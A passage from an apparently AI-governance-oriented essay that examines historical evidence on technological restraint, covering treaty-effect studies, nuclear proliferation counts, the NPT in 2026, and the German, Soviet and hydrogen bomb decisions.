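Some cases are more relevant. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. But OGAS was a civilian project stopped by an internal decision, and the radiological weapons case supports restraint only if the three governments thought the weapons were worth having. Maas accepts that motives are hard to untangle. Some technologies were abandoned because decision-makers thought they were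 unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political instability or infighting. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion in only "a few cases".

He replies to the pessimists that successes are undercounted, because people remember failed bans and forget weapons that nobody built. He also argues that the record, though imperfect, is better than one would predict from rational self-interest, and often better than people expected at the time. But forgetting can hide failures too, at least among informal understandings. Six entries in the CNAS table rest on tacit restraint or agreements that aren't legally binding, and none of them failed outright. That may be because informal restraint works well, or because an understanding that collapsed in its first year would never have got into the table.

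We can only fix this by checking the entries one by one. Adding more forgotten cancellations to a list doesn't help if half of them, like the electric car, don't show that restraint held.

### Treaties compared with no treaty

A more demanding method is to ask what would have happened without an agreement. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, attempts this for treaties in general. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, and combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones.

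The treaties each involved more than two countries and covered trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman write that some treaties may have done harm. They associate the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with increases in child labour, which may have occurred because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic rewards and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

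For treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Before it saw the results, the team had planned to compare treaties by policy area and by enforcement mechanism, as described in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. It is therefore less likely to have found the pattern by trying one comparison after another.

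The result about transparency is compatible with the game models, in which detecting cheating makes restraint possible because the other side responds to it. If nobody penalises a cheat, better information gives the cheat no reason to stop. The penalty doesn't have to be in the treaty. When two military rivals limit a weapon, each can punish the other for cheating by building the weapon again. Human rights treaties lack this kind of penalty, because a government can't punish torture abroad by torturing its own citizens.

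This study provides limited evidence about weapons because it leaves out treaties between two countries, and therefore most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but not how large it is. The same effect has roughly twice the z-statistic in a study with four times as much data.

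The method also works poorly for technologies that nobody builds. Researchers usually estimate a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, or members before and after they join. If no state has a weapon on the seabed, both comparisons show no difference, whether the treaty prevented those weapons or nobody wanted them. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied".

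CNAS finds success in most of its cases, while Hoffman's team finds that most treaties failed, because they measured different things. The CNAS table records whether states held back, and Hoffman's team asked whether they held back more than they otherwise would have. States could easily keep an agreement not to put weapons on the moon without the agreement having changed anything, since they may never have intended to put weapons there. The claim that someone else will build it anyway is about whether states held back more than they otherwise would have.

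### A base rate and its limits

The cases in these collections are spread across all five outcomes.

| Outcome | Cases from the collections |
|---|---|
| Never built | Nuclear weapons on the seabed; ammunition with undetectable fragments; blinding lasers as a weapon in service |
| Built in secret | Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 convention |
| Built late | Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines |
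| Built but not used | Neutron bombs, which several states tested but none openly built in large numbers |
| Built without delay | Submarines; bomber aircraft; nuclear power in France |

The collections support only one base rate, and it is narrow. Two researchers judged that roughly seven in ten recorded attempts by states to limit a weapon wholly or largely restrained them. The figure also depends on how the researchers divided up the cases. The table has one entry for five rounds of limits on American and Soviet or Russian nuclear forces, but two for the Outer Space Treaty.

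Missing cases could easily change the rate. If the table omitted 20 successful attempts, the true rate would be 49 out of 61, or 80 per cent. If it omitted 20 failures, the rate would be 29 out of 61, or 48 per cent. Even the lower rate is inconsistent with the view that attempts at restraint almost always fail.

No base rate is available for the claim that a rival will build the technology anyway. Calculating one would require a list of technologies that one side gave up while a competitor could and wanted to build them, along with what the competitor then did. None of these collections systematically records the competitor's programme, so seven in ten is not the chance that a rival will hold back if we do.

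## Nuclear weapons: forecasts, counts and statistical studies

Nuclear weapons come closest to providing the data that the general collections lack. Political scientists have worked out which countries considered building a bomb, which tried and which succeeded, and there are enough countries for statistical analysis. But the United States never gave up its own bomb, so the record shows how often other countries followed a leader that kept building. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when the leader stops.

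### Forecasts and the outcome

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time. Nine have them now, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, although dozens could build them.

Kennedy was drawing on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, describes it in Asterisk magazine. McNamara named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built its first bomb a few years later, but the other four never built one. McNamara also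 expected many more countries to follow as bombs became two to five times cheaper, but that never happened.

Robichaud cites a survey of expert forecasts from 1949 to 1964, an overwhelming majority of which treated the further spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to. Only three countries had the bomb when he wrote, so he was generalising from very few cases. In 1975, a year after India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might go nuclear. Three countries have gone nuclear since India: South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

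The spread also slowed. Five countries tested a bomb in the 19 years from 1945 to 1964. The next five took until 2006, when North Korea tested, and no country has joined them in the twenty years since. If technical ability had been the main obstacle, the pace should have increased, because the physics became public and the equipment got cheaper.

Kennedy was warning of a danger that he wanted governments to prevent, and they then spent decades trying to do so, so it would be unfair to call his warning simply a failed prediction. The outcome contradicts Healey's view that every capable country builds the bomb, but it doesn't show what capable countries would have done if nobody had tried to stop them.

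### How many states went on at each step

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them (55 per cent) launched one. Ten acquired weapons they could deliver, which is 59 per cent of those that launched a programme and 32 per cent of all 31. One of the ten, South Africa, later gave its weapons up.

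The share of countries that built the bomb depends heavily on which countries are counted. If fifty countries were technically capable, for example, only a fifth of them built it. But a competitor that people worry about usually has a programme already, and most countries with a programme went on to build the bomb. Much of the restraint came earlier, when governments considered a programme and decided not to start one.

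Even these basic counts are uncertain. The abstract on the site of Bleek's co-publisher, the James Martin Center, gives sixteen programmes instead of seventeen, which would raise the share that finished from 59 to 63 per cent. Researchers also define the categories differently. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way classify each country in each year as not interested, exploring, pursuing or acquiring. PNNL, an American government laboratory, used their scheme to check its own forecasting model. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke study having a programme and having weapons separately. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt study the broader category "nuclear weapons activities".

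The boundaries between these categories are unclear in practice. A government may build a plant that can make bomb fuel so that its successors can decide how to use it, and it is debatable whether that counts as exploring a bomb, pursuing one or neither. Governments also hide their programmes, so researchers revise start and end dates when new evidence comes out. For this reason, Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, ran their analysis on several sets of dates, including a new set that reflected recent revelations. Only ten countries have succeeded in building a bomb, so reclassifying one or two can change a statistical result.

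### Why some states stopped

The countries that turned back had different reasons, and few of them simply concluded that the bomb was wrong.

Sweden studied building a nuclear bomb from 1945 and gave up the idea in the 1960s. Its armed forces realised that nuclear weapons would take money from aircraft and tanks, the governing Social Democrats were divided, and many officials expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union anyway.

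South Korea and Taiwan stopped their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. South Korea began secret work in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops from the country. Washington threatened the alliance and persuaded France to cancel the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Taiwan began its programme after China's 1964 test. The United States made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA left for America.

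Argentina and Brazil are the closest nuclear example of the two-player game. Both had enrichment plants outside international inspection, and each suspected the other of seeking a bomb. In the 1980s, after both countries returned to civilian government, their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the countries set up a joint agency to inspect both programmes. But historians disagree about whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb. If it didn't, the inspections cleared up a misunderstanding, which is useful but easier than persuading a determined rival to stop.

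South Africa had built six bombs when it decided in 1989 to dismantle them. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white minority government could see that it might soon lose power. South Africa's neighbours had no nuclear weapons to give up in return. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in exchange for economic and security assistance.

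Libya renounced its programme in 2003, after years of sanctions and the interception of a ship carrying enrichment equipment. Eight years later rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up its warheads, but later invaded. Other governments have almost certainly noticed what happened to both countries, which makes the next reversal harder to negotiate.

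Domestic politics also affect which states try to build nuclear weapons. Earlier statistical studies found little difference between democracies and dictatorships, but Way and Weeks separated out "personalist" dictatorships, in which one leader controls the army, the party and the state, and found them substantially more likely to pursue the bomb. Such a leader gains protection against foreign intervention and has few colleagues who can object to the cost. However, the finding is about which states pursue the bomb, not which ones succeed. Iraq and Libya were both personalist dictatorships and neither built one, while the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India were democracies when they built theirs.

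The best-known cases fall into the five outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Never built | Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya |
| Built in secret | Israel, South Africa, Pakistan |
| Built late | India, which waited 24 years between its first test and its second; North Korea, which froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 agreement |
| Built but not used | Every country that built the bomb except the United States |
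| Built without delay | Soviet Union, Britain, France, China |

### What rivals did after a country got the bomb

A direct test of the rival claim is to check, for each country that got the bomb, whether its rivals got one too. Some rivalries are debatable, but the rough count below covers the most prominent and lists each follower once.

| Country that already had the bomb | Rivals that built one | Rivals that did not |
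|---|---|---|
| United States (1945) | Soviet Union, China, North Korea | |
| Soviet Union (1949) | Britain, France | West Germany |
| China (1964) | India | Taiwan, Japan |
| Israel (1967) | | Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria |
| India (1974) | Pakistan | |
| North Korea (2006) | | South Korea |

Seven of the sixteen rivals (44 per cent) built a bomb. The table doesn't show that the first country's bomb was the reason. Pakistan started its programme in 1972, after losing a war to India and two years before India's test. Some countries also had more than one enemy. Iraq, for example, was worried about Iran as well as Israel.

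In "Nuclear Dominoes" (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller studied how countries responded to China's nuclear test. Only India built an arsenal, which most scholars had taken as evidence that fears of a chain reaction were exaggerated. Miller found that more countries had reacted than those scholars believed. He argues that the other countries stopped short of a bomb largely because the United States expected proliferation and worked to prevent it.

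The table supports him. Of the nine rivals that didn't build nuclear weapons, West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Iran and Libya were under sanctions. Egypt comes closest to holding back without being protected or punished. The 44 per cent therefore measures what rivals do when powerful outsiders are trying to stop them, and it would probably have been higher if they had been left alone.

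The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is more optimistic about the Middle East, pointing out that Israel's bomb did not set off a regional chain reaction even though rivals surround the country. Several other countries in the region tried to get a bomb, but none has one, so a builder who predicted in 1967 that Israel's enemies would match it would have been wrong, even though some did try.

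*Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller, 2015) lists six ways one country's bomb can lead to another's. The second country may want to balance a threat or share the prestige. The first country's success may strengthen officials elsewhere who already wanted a bomb. The first country may also sell or share the technology. Its example may show that the political penalties are bearable, or that a country of its wealth and skill can build a bomb. China's test was especially alarming on the last point because China was poor. In five of the six, the follower needn't be an enemy, so a builder that considers only what its adversary would do overlooks most of the ways its own success can spread the weapon.

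Miller thinks this fear of spread changed American policy. Eisenhower had wanted European allies to have their own nuclear weapons, and Washington had offered to help the British and French programmes. After 1964, American officials concluded that they couldn't let friendly countries have the bomb and still keep it from hostile ones, so they began to oppose both. In a review published by ISSF, a forum for historians of international security, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann is less convinced that 1964 was a sharp break, because some officials had been worried earlier. In both accounts, the United States opposed the spread of the bomb in general by the end of the decade.

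### Measuring the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The main legal product of that policy was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire the bomb, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and members may share civilian nuclear technology.

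According to CSIS, no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew from the treaty three years before its first test. But sceptics say the treaty only separates countries that want a bomb from those that don't, because a government with no interest in one loses nothing by signing.

A simple comparison of a treaty's members with non-members could be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that five of a hundred countries are pursuing the bomb, and that a treaty changes nobody's behaviour. Eighty countries sign, including one of the five, and twenty stay out, including the other four. Then 1.25 per cent of members are pursuing the bomb, compared with 20 per cent of non-members, so the treaty appears to cut pursuit by a factor of sixteen.

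Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in a 2016 study, which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes. They used countries' observable characteristics to estimate how likely each was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this estimate and on other characteristics. The predicted chance that a country pursues nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

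Matching clearly improves on the simple comparison, but it can only account for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Of the 13 earlier quantitative studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

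Secrecy may bias the result further, because members that cheat are breaking a legal promise and so have more reason than non-members to hide their programmes. Iraq was a member with inspectors in the country, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a complete bomb design and 36.3 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a weapon. Experts later judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. Hidden preferences and hidden programmes both tend to make the treaty look more effective than it is, so its true effect is probably smaller than six to one. It very likely has some effect, because inspectors did uncover cheating in North Korea and reveal the extent of Iran's programme, and other governments acted on what they learned.

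The sceptics' argument also overlooks what joining institutions can reveal about a country. Kaplow (2015) argues that institutions which merely sort countries can still change events, because several of them together reveal what a country wants. In the earlier model of two states that would both prefer no weapon, each builds only if it isn't confident enough that the other will hold back. A neighbour that joins the NPT, accepts inspections and signs a regional ban on nuclear weapons gives the other state more reason for confidence. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have signed such a ban. Even if most of them never wanted a bomb, each now has less reason to worry about the others.

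### Alliances, sanctions and control of materials

The treaty has no enforcement body of its own, so it's reasonable to ask whether American power was the main reason nuclear weapons didn't spread further. A state with a reliable nuclear-armed ally has less need of its own bomb, and Bleek and Eric Lorber, in a journal issue introduced by Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), found that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) code each case by how threatened the country was, how strong it was compared with its adversaries and how much protection it had from an ally. When assessing a rival, it is more useful to consider these three factors than whether it has signed a treaty.

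Japan and West Germany could do without nuclear weapons partly because their ally, the United States, had thousands. Their restraint is good evidence that a dangerous technology need not spread to everyone who can build it, but we can't infer from it whether they would have held back if the United States had never built a bomb.

Sanctions seem to have worked mainly as a threat. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, found that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after Washington adopted sanctions policies in the late 1970s, but that the sanctions it imposed were largely ineffective. Governments that care about American trade and aid give way before sanctions begin, so only the most determined are punished. Sanctions therefore look nearly useless if judged only by the cases in which they were imposed. Miller thinks their deterrent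 effect largely accounts for the decline in proliferation.

But American pressure varied with America's other interests. The United States suspended sanctions on Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army, and Pakistan completed its bomb in the 1980s. North Korea had little American trade or aid to lose. Threats of lost aid also do not work well on a government willing to accept hardship, and Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who launched Pakistan's programme, had said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary.

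Controlling materials also helps against determined governments, because it doesn't require changing their minds. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, specialised plants. After India's test, exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of equipment they would sell only under inspection, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. These controls raised the cost of weapons programmes and slowed them down, but did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from running an illicit supply network.

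Researchers disagree about the effect of civilian nuclear trade. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that even harmless-looking help, such as training scientists, made countries more likely to pursue the bomb and to acquire it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) concludes, more reassuringly, that energy programmes make a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Both could be right. Civilian help makes a bomb more achievable, but suppliers who know this watch the recipients and threaten to cut them off, which restrains recipients only while the monitoring continues.

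The strongest evidence for the builders' pessimism is that four countries beyond the original five, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, built the bomb and still have it. North Korea left the treaty, and the other three never joined. Each faced a serious enemy and had no ally it trusted enough to protect it. Neither law nor American power stopped them, although American power was available in all four cases and did stop South Korea and Taiwan. So "power rather than law" is too simple an explanation. The treaty showed Washington where to look and gave other countries a reason to go along with its sanctions, while the inspectors' reports would have had much less effect without Washington's leverage. It is hard to separate the effects of law and power because they have operated together for most of the period researchers can study.

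### The treaty under strain in 2026

Those studies' findings may also not apply to other periods. Kaplow tested statistical models built on one period against data from others and found that the causes of proliferation had changed over time. This problem especially affects the Fuhrmann and Lupu result. Almost every country now belongs to the treaty, so the non-members in their comparison must come mostly from earlier decades.

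*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The main obstacle was Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the review process.

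The attacks on Iran can support either side of the argument about restraint. They were another attempt to prevent a bomb by force, like Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria. But they also showed other governments that accepting inspectors doesn't protect a country from being bombed, while no one has attacked North Korea's nuclear sites since it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a weapon. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, so Iran is a poor example of a faithful member, though a government looking for an excuse to leave the treaty may overlook that.

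New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, President Trump declined a Russian proposal to keep to its limits for another year and said he wanted talks that included China. China told the NPT review conference that it had no interest in such talks. The treaty's expiry weakens the five recognised nuclear states' side of the NPT bargain, their promise to work towards disarmament, though it doesn't give any new country a bomb.

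A failed conference has no legal effect on the treaty, which still has 191 member states according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). South Korea may be a more serious test. Polls over several years have found that most South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. At the conference, their government still defended the treaty and was unhappy that the final draft left out North Korea's programme. South Korea is allied with the United States, depends on trade and has a nuclear industry open to inspectors. If it built a bomb, it would do so despite all the pressures that researchers credit with stopping it in the 1970s.

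## What rivals were doing, as their archives show

Counts of nuclear programmes show how many countries followed a leader, but not whether the leader was right about a particular rival. To find that out, we need the rival's own papers, or testimony from people who worked on its programme. Both exist for three decisions that American officials made while knowing very little about the rival.

| American decision | Belief about the rival | What the rival was doing | Outcome for the rival |
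|---|---|---|---|
| To build the atomic bomb on an industrial scale (1942) | Germany might be ahead | Small-scale reactor research | Never built |
| To develop the hydrogen bomb (1950) | The Soviet Union could build one | Already working on designs | Built without delay |
| To give up biological weapons (1969) and sign a ban (1972) | The Soviet Union would comply, or gain little by cheating | Expanding its programme | Built in secret |

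The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was mistaken. The belief that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb whether or not the United States did was probably correct. The Soviet Union also violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A neutron makes a nucleus release more neutrons, which do the same to other nuclei, and the process can multiply into an explosion. When he learned in January 1939 that chemists in Berlin had split uranium nuclei, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. He and his friends planned for authors to keep sending papers to journals, to keep the credit for being first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

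Drawing on the physicists' letters and later interviews, Spencer Weart concluded in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the plan nearly worked. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but then agreed to hold back his group's results. Leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington promised their support. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it published an estimate that each split nucleus released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

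Joliot published partly because he expected other laboratories to publish if his did not, and his team would then lose the credit and perhaps its funding. Fermi had told him in February that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was studying fission. But only Paris and Columbia were doing this particular experiment. The French also thought the secret was already out, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had made the same discovery.

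If the French had agreed, the silence might not have lasted long. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all realised within about a week of one another that fission might allow a chain reaction. But the silence needed to last only until September, when war broke out and scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway. With a five-month delay, Germany could have started its programme later, or with less confidence.

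Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that predicted, in effect, how a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. At Szilard's urging, Columbia also kept secret Fermi's finding that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Physicists ran this censorship themselves, well over a year before the United States entered the war. The California team that discovered plutonium also withheld the details until after the war, as Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*.

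It is harder to say how much these secrets delayed anyone. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, ruled it out and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks Fermi's figure might have corrected their mistake and conceivably changed the course of the war. But according to Ord, Soviet physicists published a correct result for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently missed it. The Germans also worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, only two months after Turner. The silence probably set the Soviet Union back more, since its scientists learned about plutonium only from spies in 1943. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's efforts in detail, found limited or ambiguous success at best.

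### The German bomb

Many of the scientists who worked on the Allied bomb had fled the Nazis and were terrified that Hitler would get one first. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says many believed Germany might be two years ahead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own. That summer the United States moved from research to building an industry.

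Germany, by contrast, was scaling back its uranium research, which the army had taken over when the war began. On 5 December 1941 Erich Schumann, the army's physics adviser, told the research institutes that the work could continue only if it was certain to have an application "in the foreseeable future". On 16 December the army decided to cut its funding sharply and hand the project back to a civilian research council, as *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, discussed the subject with Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, in June 1942. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats that meeting as decisive, while the essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* says it only confirmed the earlier decision. Either way, Germany had chosen not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale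 by the time the United States committed to one.

Germany's nuclear project was far smaller than the American one. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, put German wartime spending on nuclear research at about 10 million marks. Germany spent about 2 billion marks, or 200 times as much, on the V-2 rocket. America's Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars.

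Historians still disagree about what the German scientists were trying to do. Mark Walker, who has studied the project's secret reports, thinks they worked hard with the resources they had, and that Germany and the United States had achieved similar results up to the summer of 1942. Popp and colleagues reply that the Germans never properly understood how an atomic bomb would work, so that a bomb programme didn't fail but "was never started". After the war, Heisenberg and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they had tried in 1941 to persuade physicists on both sides to refuse to build the bomb. Walker finds this implausible and thinks Heisenberg was trying to find out how far the Americans had got. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), a more sympathetic account, says Heisenberg judged a bomb impracticable during the war and was relieved to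 be spared a moral choice.

None of these accounts supports the Allied fear of a large German programme. But German officials stopped because of cost and time, not out of restraint, and they thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans would succeed. Walker adds that Heisenberg won continued funding in 1942 by arguing that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. German physicists were therefore also using a rival's programme to justify their own, and in their case the rival programme existed.

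The Allied fear was more reasonable in 1940 than it became later. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany could not have produced a uranium bomb during the war, but had a small chance of making a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940. The British badly underestimated the difficulty. In a 1941 report, their scientists estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost 20 million dollars. Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. The report helped persuade Washington to go ahead. German officials more accurately expected the bomb to be a huge industrial undertaking, and turned it down.

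### When the fear of Germany ended

British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. It could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and found no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought a German bomb unlikely but would not rule it out. He first wanted someone to explain away early reports that Germany was interested in uranium and had adequate supplies of ore, which almost no amount of missing evidence could have done.

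The Alsos mission, a group of American investigators who followed the Allied armies into Europe, captured German documents in Strasbourg in November 1944. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors.

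By Ord's figures, the American project spent 51 per cent of its money in 1944, after the British had reached their conclusion, and its workforce peaked at about 125,000 that June. If the claim that a rival would build the bomb had been the real reason for building it, the programme should at least have slowed as the rival disappeared.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project. He had joined to deter Hitler, but in *Rotblat Account* he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, Rotblat asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Some colleagues who had shared his fear of Germany told him they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. Rotblat's departure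 had no visible effect on the schedule, so others could do the work without him, even though it was false that Germany would build the bomb anyway.

The forum post *Are you really in a race?* compares this with the "missile gap" of 1957–62, when Americans rushed to build long-range missiles because they expected a large Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union had decided in 1958 against such a build-up. In both cases, finding out what the rival was doing would have been very useful. Yet Ord notes that Britain and the United States did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings in 1944.

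### How the American bomb helped the Soviet one

Soviet scientists were not competing seriously with the Manhattan Project during the war. The German invasion had interrupted their uranium research, and in 1943 the revived programme employed about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Much of what moved it forward came from the West.

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had made about uranium. He found none, and noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. (Ord says Soviet scientists drew this conclusion in 1940, but Flerov's letter dates from 1942.) Szilard's secrecy kept results from the Soviet Union but also showed that there was something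 to hide. Flerov's letter was probably not decisive, though, because Soviet intelligence already had a summary of the British bomb research by September 1941.

Soviet physicists learned a great deal from spies. They had considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator were evenly mixed, and had calculated that these would need enriched uranium. In 1943 they learned from espionage that the British and Americans were working with natural uranium, and they soon found that spacing lumps of uranium through the moderator worked better. By October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, had given them a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

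Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The dates of the Soviet tests fit the upper end of that range. The 1949 bomb was essentially a copy of the American one, and in 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design. Soviet troops also captured German uranium, which brought forward the country's first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year.

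The bombing of Hiroshima showed Stalin that the weapon worked. Governments had hesitated to spend heavily on a project that might fail, and with that doubt removed, Stalin expanded his programme immediately. The Soviet Union had capable physicists and an obvious motive, so it would very likely have built a bomb eventually. But it would have started with less information and less urgency if the United States had not built one first.

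In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. The plan drew on an earlier American one under which the authority would own uranium mines and the production of bomb fuel, according to excerpts in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, also wanted penalties that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. It would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions, as Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*. Hatz reviews research that attributes the plan's failure to American secrecy and domestic politics as well as the growing Cold War, and a study according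 to which the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the time of the negotiations Stalin had given his own bomb the highest priority, and Soviet scientists started their first reactor in December 1946, less than a week before the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan. Stalin would probably have gone on building even if the United States had offered to give up its bombs at the outset, but the plan's failure shows only that he would not accept Baruch's terms.

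### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Some of them wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission met in October under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought it had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Six of them signed an annex saying that the United States should never build the bomb and that refusing would set an example. They thought an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and argued that if the Soviet Union did build a hydrogen bomb, America's large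 stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

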